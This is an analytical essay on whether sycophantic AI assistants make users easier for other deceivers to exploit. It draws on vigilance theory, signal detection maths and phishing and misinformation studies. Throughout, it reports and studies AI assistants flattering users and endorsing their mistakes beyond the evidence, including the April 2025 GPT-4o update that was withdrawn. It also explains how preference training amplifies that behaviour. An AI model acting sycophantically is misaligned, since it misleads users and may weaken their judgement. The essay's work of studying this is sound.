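# Do sycophantic AI assistants weaken users' vigilance toward other deceptive agents?

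## How people decide whom to believe, and what sycophancy is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT tend to agree with their users. They accept doubtful premises, praise plans they should question, and often drop a correct answer once the user objects. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Much of their research is about how it affects the accuracy of answers or users' opinions of themselves. Fewer researchers have studied whether it changes how users judge everyone else, so that a person who spends months with an agreeable assistant becomes easier for other people or AI systems to deceive.

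Suppose Dana has talked with an AI assistant about her work, savings and family most evenings for six months, and it has nearly always told her that her plans were sensible. A stranger then sends her a friendly message saying he liked her post about saving for retirement and mentioning an investment that has done well for him. She can ignore the message, ask him questions, or send money. Would she have been more suspicious six months earlier? To answer that, we need to know exactly what the assistant did, since being agreeable is different from being nice. We also need to know how people decide whether to believe a stranger, and what it would mean to do that worse.

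### Agreement beyond the facts

An assistant is sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates a user beyond what the facts warrant. Confirming a correct sum is therefore not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The study's automatic grader first labels the user's claim (valid, refuted, contested, a matter of faith or values, and so on) and then looks at how the reply treats it. Counting agreements alone would misclassify any good assistant with a well-informed user as sycophantic.

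*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes informational, cognitive and affective sycophancy, in which the assistant goes along with the user's factual claims, evaluations or feelings, respectively. Dana's assistant might confirm a wrong figure for a fund's fees, call her plan to retire at fifty wise, or tell her she is right to be furious with her brother. The paper also describes two differences from human sycophancy. A human flatterer wants something, whereas an assistant's flattery results from training data and design choices, not a plan to gain anything. And an assistant usually flatters one person in private, while human flattery often has an audience, which may include someone who visibly doubts it.

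Warmth is a friendly, caring tone, which can come with or without sycophancy. A curt assistant can endorse everything it reads, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) observes that assistants can be supportive and still criticise. Experiments can separate the two. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants that had identical instructions on tone, so that they differed only in how they treated the participant's views. In a study with 224 participants, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) separately varied how complimentary an assistant was and how ready it was to change its position, and found that the effect of each on trust depended on the other.

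Warmth and sycophancy tend to occur together in ordinary use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model to be warm made it less accurate and more sycophantic. Users' impressions of warmth track sycophancy less closely. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies that ranged from critical to extravagantly validating. They rated the critical replies least warm, but beyond that, warmth ratings did not rise steadily with validation. The exception was conflicts within personal relationships, where ratings rose again for the most extravagant replies.

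This matters for Dana because the stranger is warm too. If her months with the assistant taught her to relax around a friendly tone, a friendly assistant that corrected her whenever she was wrong might have done the same damage. It would not have done so if she had learned to relax around agreement instead. An experiment that compares a gushing assistant with a cold, critical one cannot separate the two effects, because the assistants differ in both warmth and agreement.

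### Why assistants do it

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like agreement and developers train assistants on what people like. The model first learns to predict a large amount of text (pre-training), then to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning). In a later stage, often reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare pairs of answers, a scoring program learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the model so that its answers score higher. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the program learns to score those answers higher, and the adjustment makes the model more likely to agree with users.

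Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring replies, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Endorsement of a false claim becomes more common exactly when the endorsing replies have a larger average multiplier than the other replies. In an invented example, a model endorses a user's mistake 30 per cent of the time before this stage, every endorsing reply scores half a point more than every correcting one, and β is 2. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by e, about 2.7, and raises the rate to about 54 per cent. A modest preference among raters can therefore make the assistant endorse mistakes much more often, although the rate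 barely changes if the model almost never endorsed the mistake to begin with.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI launched the update partly because trial users had liked it.

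Still, human approval cannot fully explain sycophancy, and recent measurements suggest that it explains less than previously thought. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human comparisons between replies. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common outcome, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. But in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, the margin reached 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or personal relations, which is perhaps where people most want to hear that they are right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models after each training stage on three measures of sycophancy. By the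 end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they had after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. However, these models are small, and larger models wrote many of the example answers they were trained on. Those larger models had themselves gone through preference training, so human approval may have influenced the small models indirectly.

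The answer also depends on which behaviour one counts. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of openly available models and found that models defer to claims in the question from pre-training onward. Giving up a stated answer because the user objects was largely absent after pre-training but appeared in every version with further training. Yang and colleagues, however, found that models often gave way straight after pre-training. Some of the disagreement may arise because Yang and colleagues' simulated users escalated to reasons and citations, while Yao and colleagues tested whether models would give way using only the objection "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

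It seems that training on approval can amplify sycophancy and that much of it comes from earlier stages of training. The source matters less to Dana than the effect, which is that her assistant's agreement is weaker evidence that she is right than the same agreement from a frank friend would be.

### What a hearer does

The standard account of how people protect themselves against false information comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010). Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental processes by which people check whether a speaker and a message deserve belief. Sperber and colleagues argue that people gain enormously from what others tell them, but that a speaker's interests rarely match the hearer's exactly, and a speaker who wants an effect does best to send whatever message produces it, true or false. If hearers had no defence, listening would often leave them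 worse off. Since people go on listening, they must be able to place their trust well enough to benefit on average. Sperber and colleagues infer that the ability to communicate and the ability to be vigilant evolved together.

The account depends on the distinction between understanding a statement and accepting it. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Barbara, who has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner. Andy, who thought Joan was an underpaid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara answers that Joan has money. To understand her answer, Andy has to work out what would be worth telling him if it were true, namely that Joan can easily afford champagne. He can understand this without believing it. On this view, understanding requires a tentative and easily withdrawn trust, in which the hearer interprets the words as though he were going to accept them.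 The same words also trigger his vigilance, and whether he accepts them depends on whether that vigilance gives him a reason for doubt.

People can have reason to doubt a claim because of its content or its source. If the stranger promises Dana twenty per cent a month, the content ought to trouble her. A reliable source has to be competent, which means having genuine information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it with this particular hearer. Both vary with topic and occasion. For example, a friend may give excellent advice about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Tracking all this for every informant takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues note that people commonly rely on general impressions, which take less. They cite an experiment in which participants judged the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and these judgments correlated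 at 0.73 with judgments made without a time limit. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and informants who have been right before.

A friendly tone suggests benevolence, and someone who agrees with Dana will seem competent to her, at least if she thinks she is right. Both friendliness and agreement are easy to fake.

Vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues call it the opposite of *blind* trust and illustrate the difference with a crowded street. People walk without fear very close to strangers who could bump into them by accident or on purpose. As they walk, they watch where others are heading and look out for anyone absent-minded or aggressive. This watching is usually too slight to notice or to spoil the walk, but it increases when the situation requires. People can trust each other in the street largely because they are all watching.

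The example supports two predictions about Dana. If people adjust their vigilance to their surroundings, half a year with an assistant that seems to give her no reason for caution might lower hers. But a walker who leaves an empty park for a busy street becomes watchful again, and the stranger's message may have the same effect on Dana. Sperber and colleagues do not settle which comparison fits better.

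### Do people believe by default?

An older, less flattering view is that people first believe what they hear and check it later, if at all. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert revived this idea from Spinoza. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the mind to a library that labels only its fiction, so a new book without a label is taken for fact until someone reads it. They tested the idea by interrupting people while they were processing new claims.

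Thirty-five students saw sentences that supposedly taught them Hopi nouns, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The nouns were nonsense, so the students could not rely on prior knowledge. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button at once. Afterwards the students had to say which sentences had been true. The interruption did not lower their score on true sentences, which they identified correctly 55 per cent of the time without it and 58 per cent with it. On false sentences their score fell from 55 to 35 per cent, and the share they mistook for true rose from 21 to 33 per cent. A habit of guessing "true" does not explain this, because when students mistook a sentence they had never seen for a familiar one, they called it false more often than true.

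If Gilbert is right, disbelief is an extra step that takes effort, and people who are distracted or disinclined to make the effort will be left with false beliefs. An assistant that never gave Dana occasion to practise that step might leave her disinclined to take it.

Sperber and colleagues reply that the test sentences were irrelevant to the people who read them. Nothing follows from learning that a twyrin is not a doctor, so readers have no reason to spend effort on it. They cite experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), who used a similar procedure with sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance. Defenders of the default view accept that people become critical when circumstances call for it, but Sperber and colleagues argue that people could not recognise such circumstances unless they were already vigilant.

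Later experiments have mostly strengthened the reply. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, found that people efficiently rejected false statements about which they had relevant knowledge, even while doing a second task. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. When the claims were plausible, people mistook false for true more often than the reverse, as Gilbert would expect, but when the claims were implausible, they more often mistook true for false.

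The default view still has support. In 1993, Gilbert tested it with crime reports instead of nonsense words, using the colour of the ink to mark some statements as false. According to Richter and colleagues, readers who were under time pressure or doing a second task took false statements for true, and this influenced the prison terms they recommended. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2014) holds that people generally believe what others tell them even when they know it to be false. But as with the nonsense words, readers had no prior knowledge of the suspect in the crime reports, who was invented, and the original result rests on two interrupted false sentences per student. The evidence best fits a more limited claim, that people check quickly and without much effort when they know something to check against, and lean towards acceptance when they do not.

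That doesn't help Dana much. The investment is unfamiliar to her, so she has little to check claims against and has to rely mostly on her judgement of a source that is being nice to her.

### What weaker vigilance would look like in numbers

"Her guard is down" can mean two different things, and signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, tells them apart. The picture behind it is simple. Every message leaves the reader with some degree of suspicion. Deceptive messages leave more on average than honest ones, but the two ranges overlap, and the reader flags a message when the suspicion passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages and expresses how well the reader tells deceptive messages from honest ones. The criterion, c, is the place of the threshold, that is, how much suspicion the reader needs before treating a message as deceptive.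 Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out how to compute such measures. With H for the share of deceptive messages that the reader flags (hits) and F for the share of honest ones (false alarms),

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard bell curve: 50 per cent gives 0, and 10 per cent gives about −1.28.

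Suppose that before Dana had the assistant, she would have flagged 60 of 100 deceptive messages and 10 of 100 honest ones. Then z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5 and c is about 0.5. The table compares this baseline with three ways she might have changed.

| Dana's state | Deceptive flagged (of 100) | Honest flagged (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 60 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
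| Needs more suspicion, discriminates as well | 48 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Discriminates less well, same threshold | 45 | 17 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Needs less suspicion, discriminates as well | 71 | 17 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Deceptive messages get past Dana at similar rates in the second and third rows, 52 or 55 in 100, up from 40. Only the honest messages show what has changed. In the second row she has become less suspicious of everyone and flags fewer honest messages, while in the third she has become somewhat worse at telling honest messages from deceptive ones and flags more. A study that sends people only deceptive messages and counts how many they believe therefore cannot distinguish the two changes. Honest messages alone would not be enough either, because a *warier* Dana (the last row) flags 17 of them, the same number as in the third row. A single accuracy score is also ambiguous. *Email fraud*, a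 study of how people respond to genuine and fraudulent emails, found average performance of 68 per cent, which could reflect too much suspicion or too little.

Researchers already measure people this way. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, participants rate 40 emails, some safe and some from fraudsters trying to steal passwords, on a four-point scale from definitely safe to definitely suspicious. A phishing email placed in either of the two suspicious categories counts as a hit. Canfield and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, found that detection ability and the readiness to say "phishing" both matter, and that people perform differently when they judge a message than when they decide what to do about it. This difference matters here because Dana loses money through her actions,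 which a test of her judgment may not predict.

A change in the criterion can be as serious as a loss of sensitivity, even though it leaves the ability to detect deception intact. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, compared ways to reduce phishing risk and concluded that shifting people's response bias brings more net benefit than raising their sensitivity. If so, an influence that shifted the bias the wrong way could do real harm to people who can still tell deception from honesty as well as before. But a higher criterion need not be an error. Someone who has come to think deception is rare has some reason to demand more evidence before suspecting it, though that belief would not justify a loss of sensitivity.

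Weaker vigilance means a higher c or a lower d′ towards sources other than the assistant than the same person would have had without the assistant.

### The links the claim needs

Four things must all be true for the assistant to have made Dana easier to deceive by making her less vigilant. First, it must have agreed with her beyond what the facts supported, much enough and for long enough that she could learn from it. Second, this must have changed an expectation, for instance by teaching her that people who are pleasant and agree with her mean well and know what they are talking about. Third, she must apply that expectation to a stranger, not only to the assistant. Fourth, a deceiver must get something from her that he would not have got before.

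This claim requires all four links to hold, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 24 per cent of the time. No experiment has yet followed people from months with a sycophantic assistant to an encounter with a stranger's lie. The existing evidence covers only single links, and some of it comes from research unrelated to chatbots, so applying it to Dana is an inference.

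The carry-over looks like the most doubtful link. Somebody who learns that one colleague praises everything may well conclude that praise means little, and does not usually conclude that everyone's praise is sincere. But the assistant could also harm Dana without any carry-over. She might judge the stranger exactly as she would have half a year ago, with the same d′ and c, but be so much surer of her judgement that she no longer rings her brother before sending the money.

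## The case that constant agreement lowers people's guard toward everyone

Overconfidence could harm Dana even if she were as suspicious of strangers as ever, but it would be more worrying if she had also become less suspicious. People learn from experience how much suspicion they need, and Dana talks to her assistant more than to almost anyone else. It is articulate, patient and always on her side, and trusting it has never visibly harmed her. After six months, she may expect less deception, regard a lot of praise as normal, and seldom ask herself whether to believe a speaker. If these changes carry over to how she treats other people, the stranger benefits from all of them.

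This argument combines claims from several authors. Some argue that assistants get past people's vigilance, and others that constant validation changes what users expect or weakens their judgement. Research on email fraud offers a parallel for how people respond to rare threats. The last step, that trusting an assistant makes users easier for someone else to swindle, is an inference from their work.

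### Honest non-signals

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, gives the fullest account of how an assistant might get past users' vigilance. He starts from Sperber and colleagues' theory and asks what happens when people apply their vigilance to a speaker unlike any human. An assistant is fluent and helpful, and it has no visible interest in whether the user believes it. Maynard calls such characteristics "honest non-signals" because the assistant really has them, but they aren't evidence of what they would indicate in a person. Someone who speaks fluently about pension law has usually studied it, and someone who spends an evening on another person's pension usually cares about that person. An assistant produces fluent prose and patient attention with almost no effort, and does so just as readily when it is wrong.

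Maynard argues that people discount advertising slogans and similar messages because they can see that these take little effort to produce and that the advertiser wants their money. An assistant's answer looks as if it took effort, fits the user's own situation and has no obvious sales motive, so users may not discount it in the same way. People also become more critical when they recognise an attempt to persuade them, but they may never recognise one in a conversation that is presented as help.

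He proposes four ways an assistant could lower users' guard, and says there may be others. Fluent text feels truer, even to readers who know better. Warmth combined with apparent competence suggests a trustworthy expert, although the assistant loses nothing if its advice is bad. Users may let the assistant evaluate for them, by asking it whether an argument is good or a source is reliable. And an assistant's sycophancy may lack the signs by which people recognise a flatterer, because the assistant has no scheme to hide. Only the last of these depends on sycophancy, since a blunt assistant that never flattered anyone could still write fluently, seem expert and evaluate things for users.

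Nearly all of this concerns trust in the assistant. The wider claim rests on one remark by Maynard, that bypassing vigilance matters even when an assistant's answers are good, since the process "generalizes to contexts where the content may not be". He does not explain how it generalizes, and he may mean only other questions to the same assistant. His main analogy suggests a narrower effect. He compares vigilance to an immune system that misses a new pathogen because it has no template for it, but that system would still recognise old pathogens. Similarly, an assistant could get past Dana's guard every evening and leave her as alert as before to human swindlers, whose tricks are familiar.

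The analogy is less comforting if the stranger is a chatbot. A swindler's chatbot would be as fluent and patient as Dana's assistant, so it might get past her vigilance for the same reasons, even if Dana herself hadn't changed. This too goes beyond what Maynard claims, since he discusses only systems designed to be useful and leaves intentional manipulation to be treated separately. It also matters to his argument that a swindler's chatbot, unlike her assistant, must eventually ask her for money.

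Nobody had directly tested Maynard's hypothesis when he wrote, and he describes it as a way of generating hypotheses, not confirming them. He expects weaker effects when users have been warned, know the subject well, compare several sources, repeatedly discover the assistant's errors or know that a decision is important. Sending a stranger her savings is an important decision, so on his account Dana should be fairly well protected at that moment. But the stranger opens with a compliment about her post, and she may decide whether he is a decent person long before money comes up. Maynard also allows that the effect may be domain-specific. If it doesn't even extend from casual questions to medical ones, it is unlikely to extend from an assistant to other people.

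The broader view does get some support from his belief that people learn much of their vigilance, as when they became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century. If experience can teach people suspicion, different experience can presumably reduce it, and an agreeable assistant might do so in several ways.

### Learning that deception is rare

How suspicious a person ought to be depends on how common deception is and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the share of messages that she believes to be deceptive, and suppose that a particular message is L times as likely to come from a deceiver as from an honest person. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is deceptive are L × p/(1 − p). Flagging the message is worthwhile when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. That happens when L is greater than

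β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for honest messages and one for deceptive ones, this corresponds to a criterion of

c = ln β / d′

Suppose d′ is 1.5 and falling for a deceptive message is nine times as bad as rejecting an honest one. The table shows the best threshold for different beliefs about how common deception is, and the resulting errors.

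| Believed share of deceptive messages | β | c | Deceptive messages missed | Honest messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 23% | 23% |
| 5% | 2.1 | 0.5 | 40% | 11% |
| 2.5% | 4.3 | 1.0 | 59% | 4% |
| 1% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 80% | 1% |

Someone who halves her estimate of how many messages are deceptive, from 10 to 5 per cent, will miss about 40 per cent of the deceptive ones instead of 23, even though she can still tell deceptive messages from honest ones as well as before. Dana's original criterion of 0.5 puts her in the 5 per cent row, and if she halved her estimate to 2.5 per cent, she would miss 59 per cent of deceptive messages.

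If the true rate of deception is still 10 per cent but a user acts as if it were 5 per cent, deceivers succeed nearly twice as often. The total harm from her errors rises by only about 12 per cent, however, because she also wrongly distrusts fewer honest people.

The mechanism works only if Dana revises p for strangers and not just for the assistant. Suppose someone's estimate of 10 per cent rests on a hundred remembered encounters with strangers, ten of them dishonest. She then has a hundred conversations with an assistant and notices no deception. She may well have missed some sycophancy, which *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) observes can go undetected because of people's confirmation bias. If she counts each conversation as much as an encounter with a stranger, her estimate falls to 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. If she gives each conversation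 a tenth of that weight, it falls only to about 9 per cent, and her misses rise from 23 to 25 per cent. If she gives the conversations no weight, nothing changes. The formula doesn't determine which weight Dana would use. Giving the conversations little weight seems sensible, since an assistant's behaviour is almost no evidence of what strangers want.

Phishing experiments offer a parallel, because they test whether people miss more attacks when attacks are rare. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. But the sample was small (33 students, according to the security company Kaspersky), and each person in the 1 per cent condition saw only about three attacks. In a master's thesis, *An Exploration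 of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the result with a larger set of real emails. Wei compared rates of 1, 3, 5 and 20 per cent and found no significant difference in misses, in how readily people judged an email to be phishing (criterion), or in how well they told phishing from legitimate email (sensitivity).

In larger experiments, the frequency of attacks does change the criterion. *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?* (Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez, 2024) reports d′ and c before and after 593 participants trained on 40 emails, of which 10, 20 or 30 were phishing. The frequency of phishing had a large effect on the change in c and no significant effect on the change in d′, as the formula predicts. Deducting a point for each wrong answer made no significant difference.

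However, most of the change was towards greater suspicion. After training with 50 or 75 per cent phishing, people needed less suspicion to flag an email, while after training with 25 per cent they needed only slightly more. In an earlier experiment with the same task, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) set the rate before and after training at 20 per cent, so even the low-frequency group had not trained in an unusually safe inbox. The result shows that many attacks make people warier, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a long spell without any makes them careless.

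Laboratory studies may struggle to show that constant agreement lowers people's guard. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of phishing detection, used equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails, and it lists this as a limitation because most people receive far fewer fraudulent emails than genuine ones. A test in which half the messages are fraudulent could make participants suspicious again, hiding the loss of suspicion it was meant to measure.

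Research on news is closer to Dana's situation because it looks at what people carry with them out of a safe environment. In *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, Orchinik (2024) randomly assigned people to news feeds in which most headlines were true or most were false. People made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever type was rarer, so after many true headlines they were more likely to believe a false one. In Orchinik's computational model, this happens because people form intuitions that work like prior beliefs about how much of the content is true. These intuitions carried over into new environments. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports the same pattern in a replication with incentives, but more cautiously describes the learned intuitions as persisting only partially.

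A similar effect appears in children, and it carries over to new subjects and speakers. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024), young children judged ten statements about animals. Half the children heard only true statements, and the others heard some false ones. All were then told that every "zorpie", a kind of alien, has three eyes under its glasses, and they could check up to 20 zorpies before deciding whether to believe it. Those who had heard only true statements checked 2.2 on average, and the others 6.6. In a second experiment, each statement came in a different voice, as a separate search result. Children still checked more zorpies the more falsehoods they had heard, so they had learned how reliable their surroundings were in general, not just how reliable one speaker was.

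This is the best evidence here that a lowered guard could carry over. But neither experiment with the children included a group that had heard no statements. The all-true group may have checked as little as children normally do, while the falsehoods made the other group more careful. Orchinik's comparison between mostly true and mostly false feeds leaves the same doubt. This matters for Dana because the claim is that the assistant has lowered her vigilance below its usual level. These participants also had good reason to treat the new items as more of the same, since they came from the same experimenter in the same session, whereas a stranger's message is less obviously a continuation of last night's chat.

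### Getting used to flattery

Dana could also lose one of the cues she uses to detect deception, even if her beliefs about how common it is stay the same. A stranger who is unusually complimentary ought to make her wonder what he wants, but if she is used to constant praise from her assistant, his compliments may not seem unusual.

Suppose honest strangers average 4 on a ten-point scale of warmth and swindlers average 7. If Dana expects a 4, a swindler's warmth stands out. But if months of lavish praise from an AI assistant have taught her to expect a 7, the swindler seems normal and honest strangers seem rather cold.

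The harm depends on how she uses warmth as a cue. If only excessive warmth makes her suspicious, neither group now seems too warm to her, so warmth no longer helps her tell them apart and her d′ falls. If coldness reassures her as much as warmth alarms her, she can still use the difference in warmth between the groups, and the effect is the same as raising her criterion. The first seems more likely, since few people treat a curt message as a sign of honesty.

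Users are therefore more likely to become less sensitive to flattery than to start believing that deception is rare. Getting used to flattery would make them more vulnerable only to friendly fraudsters. Believing that deception is rare would make them more vulnerable to every kind of fraud, including a cold demand to pay a fake invoice.

A harsher version of the idea is that users come to trust honest people less. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that repeated validation can teach a user "that disagreement is a failure of care". If Dana has learned that lesson, she will hold her brother's doubts about the investment against him and think better of the stranger for being enthusiastic. Xu and colleagues make this point as part of an ethical argument, without data. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* does cite evidence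 that sycophantic AI lowers people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, as one would expect if their standard had shifted. But people can become less satisfied with their friends without becoming more likely to trust a swindler.

The same paper, however, cites a finding that flattery influences people even when they recognise it as insincere. If noticing flattery gives little protection, Dana loses little when she stops noticing it.

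### Handing over the judging

People often get worse at things they stop doing, and this may include judging claims and sources. Maynard is concerned about users who ask an assistant what to think or whether to trust a source. The answers may be good, and any harm would come from users no longer making these judgements themselves. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) calls this risk "cognitive deskilling", and Du and colleagues suggest that consistent validation may encourage over-reliance and weaken independent judgement. Xu and colleagues add that the damage typically appears later, partly as less willingness to consult sources that might disagree.

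These are mostly warnings, but Maynard does cite data from a 2025 study by Gerlich. Among its 666 participants, more frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. This is a correlation, and Maynard himself points out that people less inclined to think critically may simply use AI more.

Even if disuse weakens judgement, it is unclear how much sycophancy contributes to that disuse. An assistant needs some idea of what a user thinks of a plan before it can be sycophantic about it. When Dana says she has decided to retire at fifty and the assistant praises the decision, she has already formed her own judgement, however poor. If she instead asks an open question and adopts the answer, she practises her judgement less, but the assistant also has less of an opinion to flatter. An accurate, candid assistant might cause more disuse than a sycophantic one, because users would have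 better reason to rely on it. Sycophancy could still increase disuse by making the assistant pleasant enough to consult about everything.

Dana may also ask the assistant about the stranger. If she writes that she has met a kind man with a promising investment, a sycophantic assistant may agree that he sounds genuine. She could lose a lot of money as a result, but that would be a failure of the assistant's judgement, and her own vigilance towards strangers need not have changed. Disuse matters when she doesn't ask and has to judge the stranger herself after months without practice.

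### Epistemic credulity

The view assumes that a person can be not vigilant enough in general, and not just towards one source. Campbell, Tanzer and colleagues call this epistemic credulity in *Development and validation of a self-report measure of epistemic trust* (2021). They define it as a pronounced lack of vigilance and discrimination, which leaves a person open to misinformation and exploitation. They distinguish it from epistemic trust, a selective openness to learning from others, and from epistemic mistrust, a tendency to treat any source as unreliable or ill-intentioned.

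People taking the questionnaire rate how far they agree with 15 statements, from 1 to 7. One of the credulity items describes being easily persuaded when talking to different people, even against one's earlier beliefs. In samples of 500 and 705 British adults, people with higher credulity scores tended to report more childhood abuse and neglect, more symptoms of mental illness and more difficulty understanding mental states. The first sample was also asked about relationships and confidence, and its more credulous members tended to report less secure attachment and less belief in their ability to cope. The correlations were small to moderate, mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. When most of the first sample answered again three weeks later, their credulity scores correlated at 0.70 with the earlier ones, so the questionnaire seems to measure something fairly stable.

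Tanzer, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy*, showed 20 real and fake headlines to two British samples and found that more credulous people were worse at telling them apart. These people rated fake headlines as more accurate but did not rate real ones significantly higher, which looks more like a weaker ability to tell true from false than a general readiness to believe. The effects were small, and even with education, age and other characteristics included, the statistical models explained only 7 or 8 per cent of the differences between people.

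Schwarzer, Behringer and colleagues (2026), in *Replicability or revision?*, gave the German version of the questionnaire to 567 students and found that neither the original three-part structure nor a shortened version fitted the answers acceptably. Credulity was still related to the other measures in the expected way. They also cite evidence that psychosocial interventions can change people's scores on these scales, so stability over three weeks does not rule out change over six months.

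The claim about assistants fits poorly with this school's theory, which holds that neglect, abuse and other adverse experiences make people credulous. An assistant that praises Dana every evening resembles none of these. Feeling understood is supposed to foster epistemic *trust*, which was practically uncorrelated with credulity in Campbell and colleagues' data. An assistant might therefore make Dana more open to learning from people without making her more gullible. One could reply that the assistant only makes her feel understood, and that openness based on a false impression may be less discriminating, but the questionnaire data do not test that conjecture.

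Finding that heavy users of agreeable assistants score high on credulity would not settle the matter either. Schwarzer and colleagues' overview links credulity to loneliness, and lonely people may be especially drawn to an assistant that is always available and kind. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure people's credulity before they start using the assistant and again after months of use, and compare them with similar people assigned a less agreeable one.

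## The case that people judge each source separately, and that flattery can make them wary

Sceptics can grant that Dana trusts her assistant too much and still doubt that this changes how she treats anyone else. They think people judge how far to trust each speaker separately. Six months with a pleasant assistant would teach Dana about the assistant but nothing about the stranger. A bolder version of this view holds that people who are flattered a lot learn to distrust flattery, which would make Dana harder to swindle. Most of the evidence for either version concerns human speakers.

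### Open vigilance

The best-known defence of ordinary people's judgement is Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Mercier, a cognitive scientist who helped write Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance, argues that people are far less gullible than most of us think. He calls their defences "open vigilance" because they keep out harmful beliefs but still let people change their minds for good reasons. His main evidence is that mass persuasion, from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, nearly always fails. When people do fall for quack medicine or wild rumours, he attributes it to flaws in mechanisms that otherwise work well.

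These mechanisms weigh a speaker's competence and motives, as in Sperber and colleagues' account. The 2025 paper *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* makes a similar case, starting from the observation that many people trust teachers and scientists while few trust lobbyists or politicians. If Dana weighs advice in this way, she won't treat her assistant's good manners as evidence about a man who might profit from her investment.

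Mercier also answers the worry that Dana's judgement will weaken from disuse. He holds that vigilance has a conservative core, which rejects whatever clashes with a person's beliefs. The more sophisticated mechanisms, which weigh a speaker's competence or the quality of an argument, mostly allow people to accept more than the core would. Damage to them should therefore make people stubborn instead of gullible. That would protect Dana from absurd claims, but a friendly man's claim to have a decent investment doesn't clash with anything she believes.

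He also thinks people err more by trusting too little than by trusting too much, partly because they are less likely to discover the first kind of mistake. If Dana trusts a swindler, she will probably find out, but if she ignores good advice from an honest stranger, she never learns what she missed and has no reason to change. Someone who starts out too suspicious might even benefit from an assistant that made her a little less so.

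The failure of mass persuasion probably offers little reassurance about fraud, because fraudsters can succeed even if nearly all their attempts fail. A swindler who writes to 10,000 people and persuades one in a thousand has ten victims. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts Mercier's claim that gullibility is exaggerated but finds his separate claim that vigilance makes deception rare and mostly unsuccessful much less persuasive.

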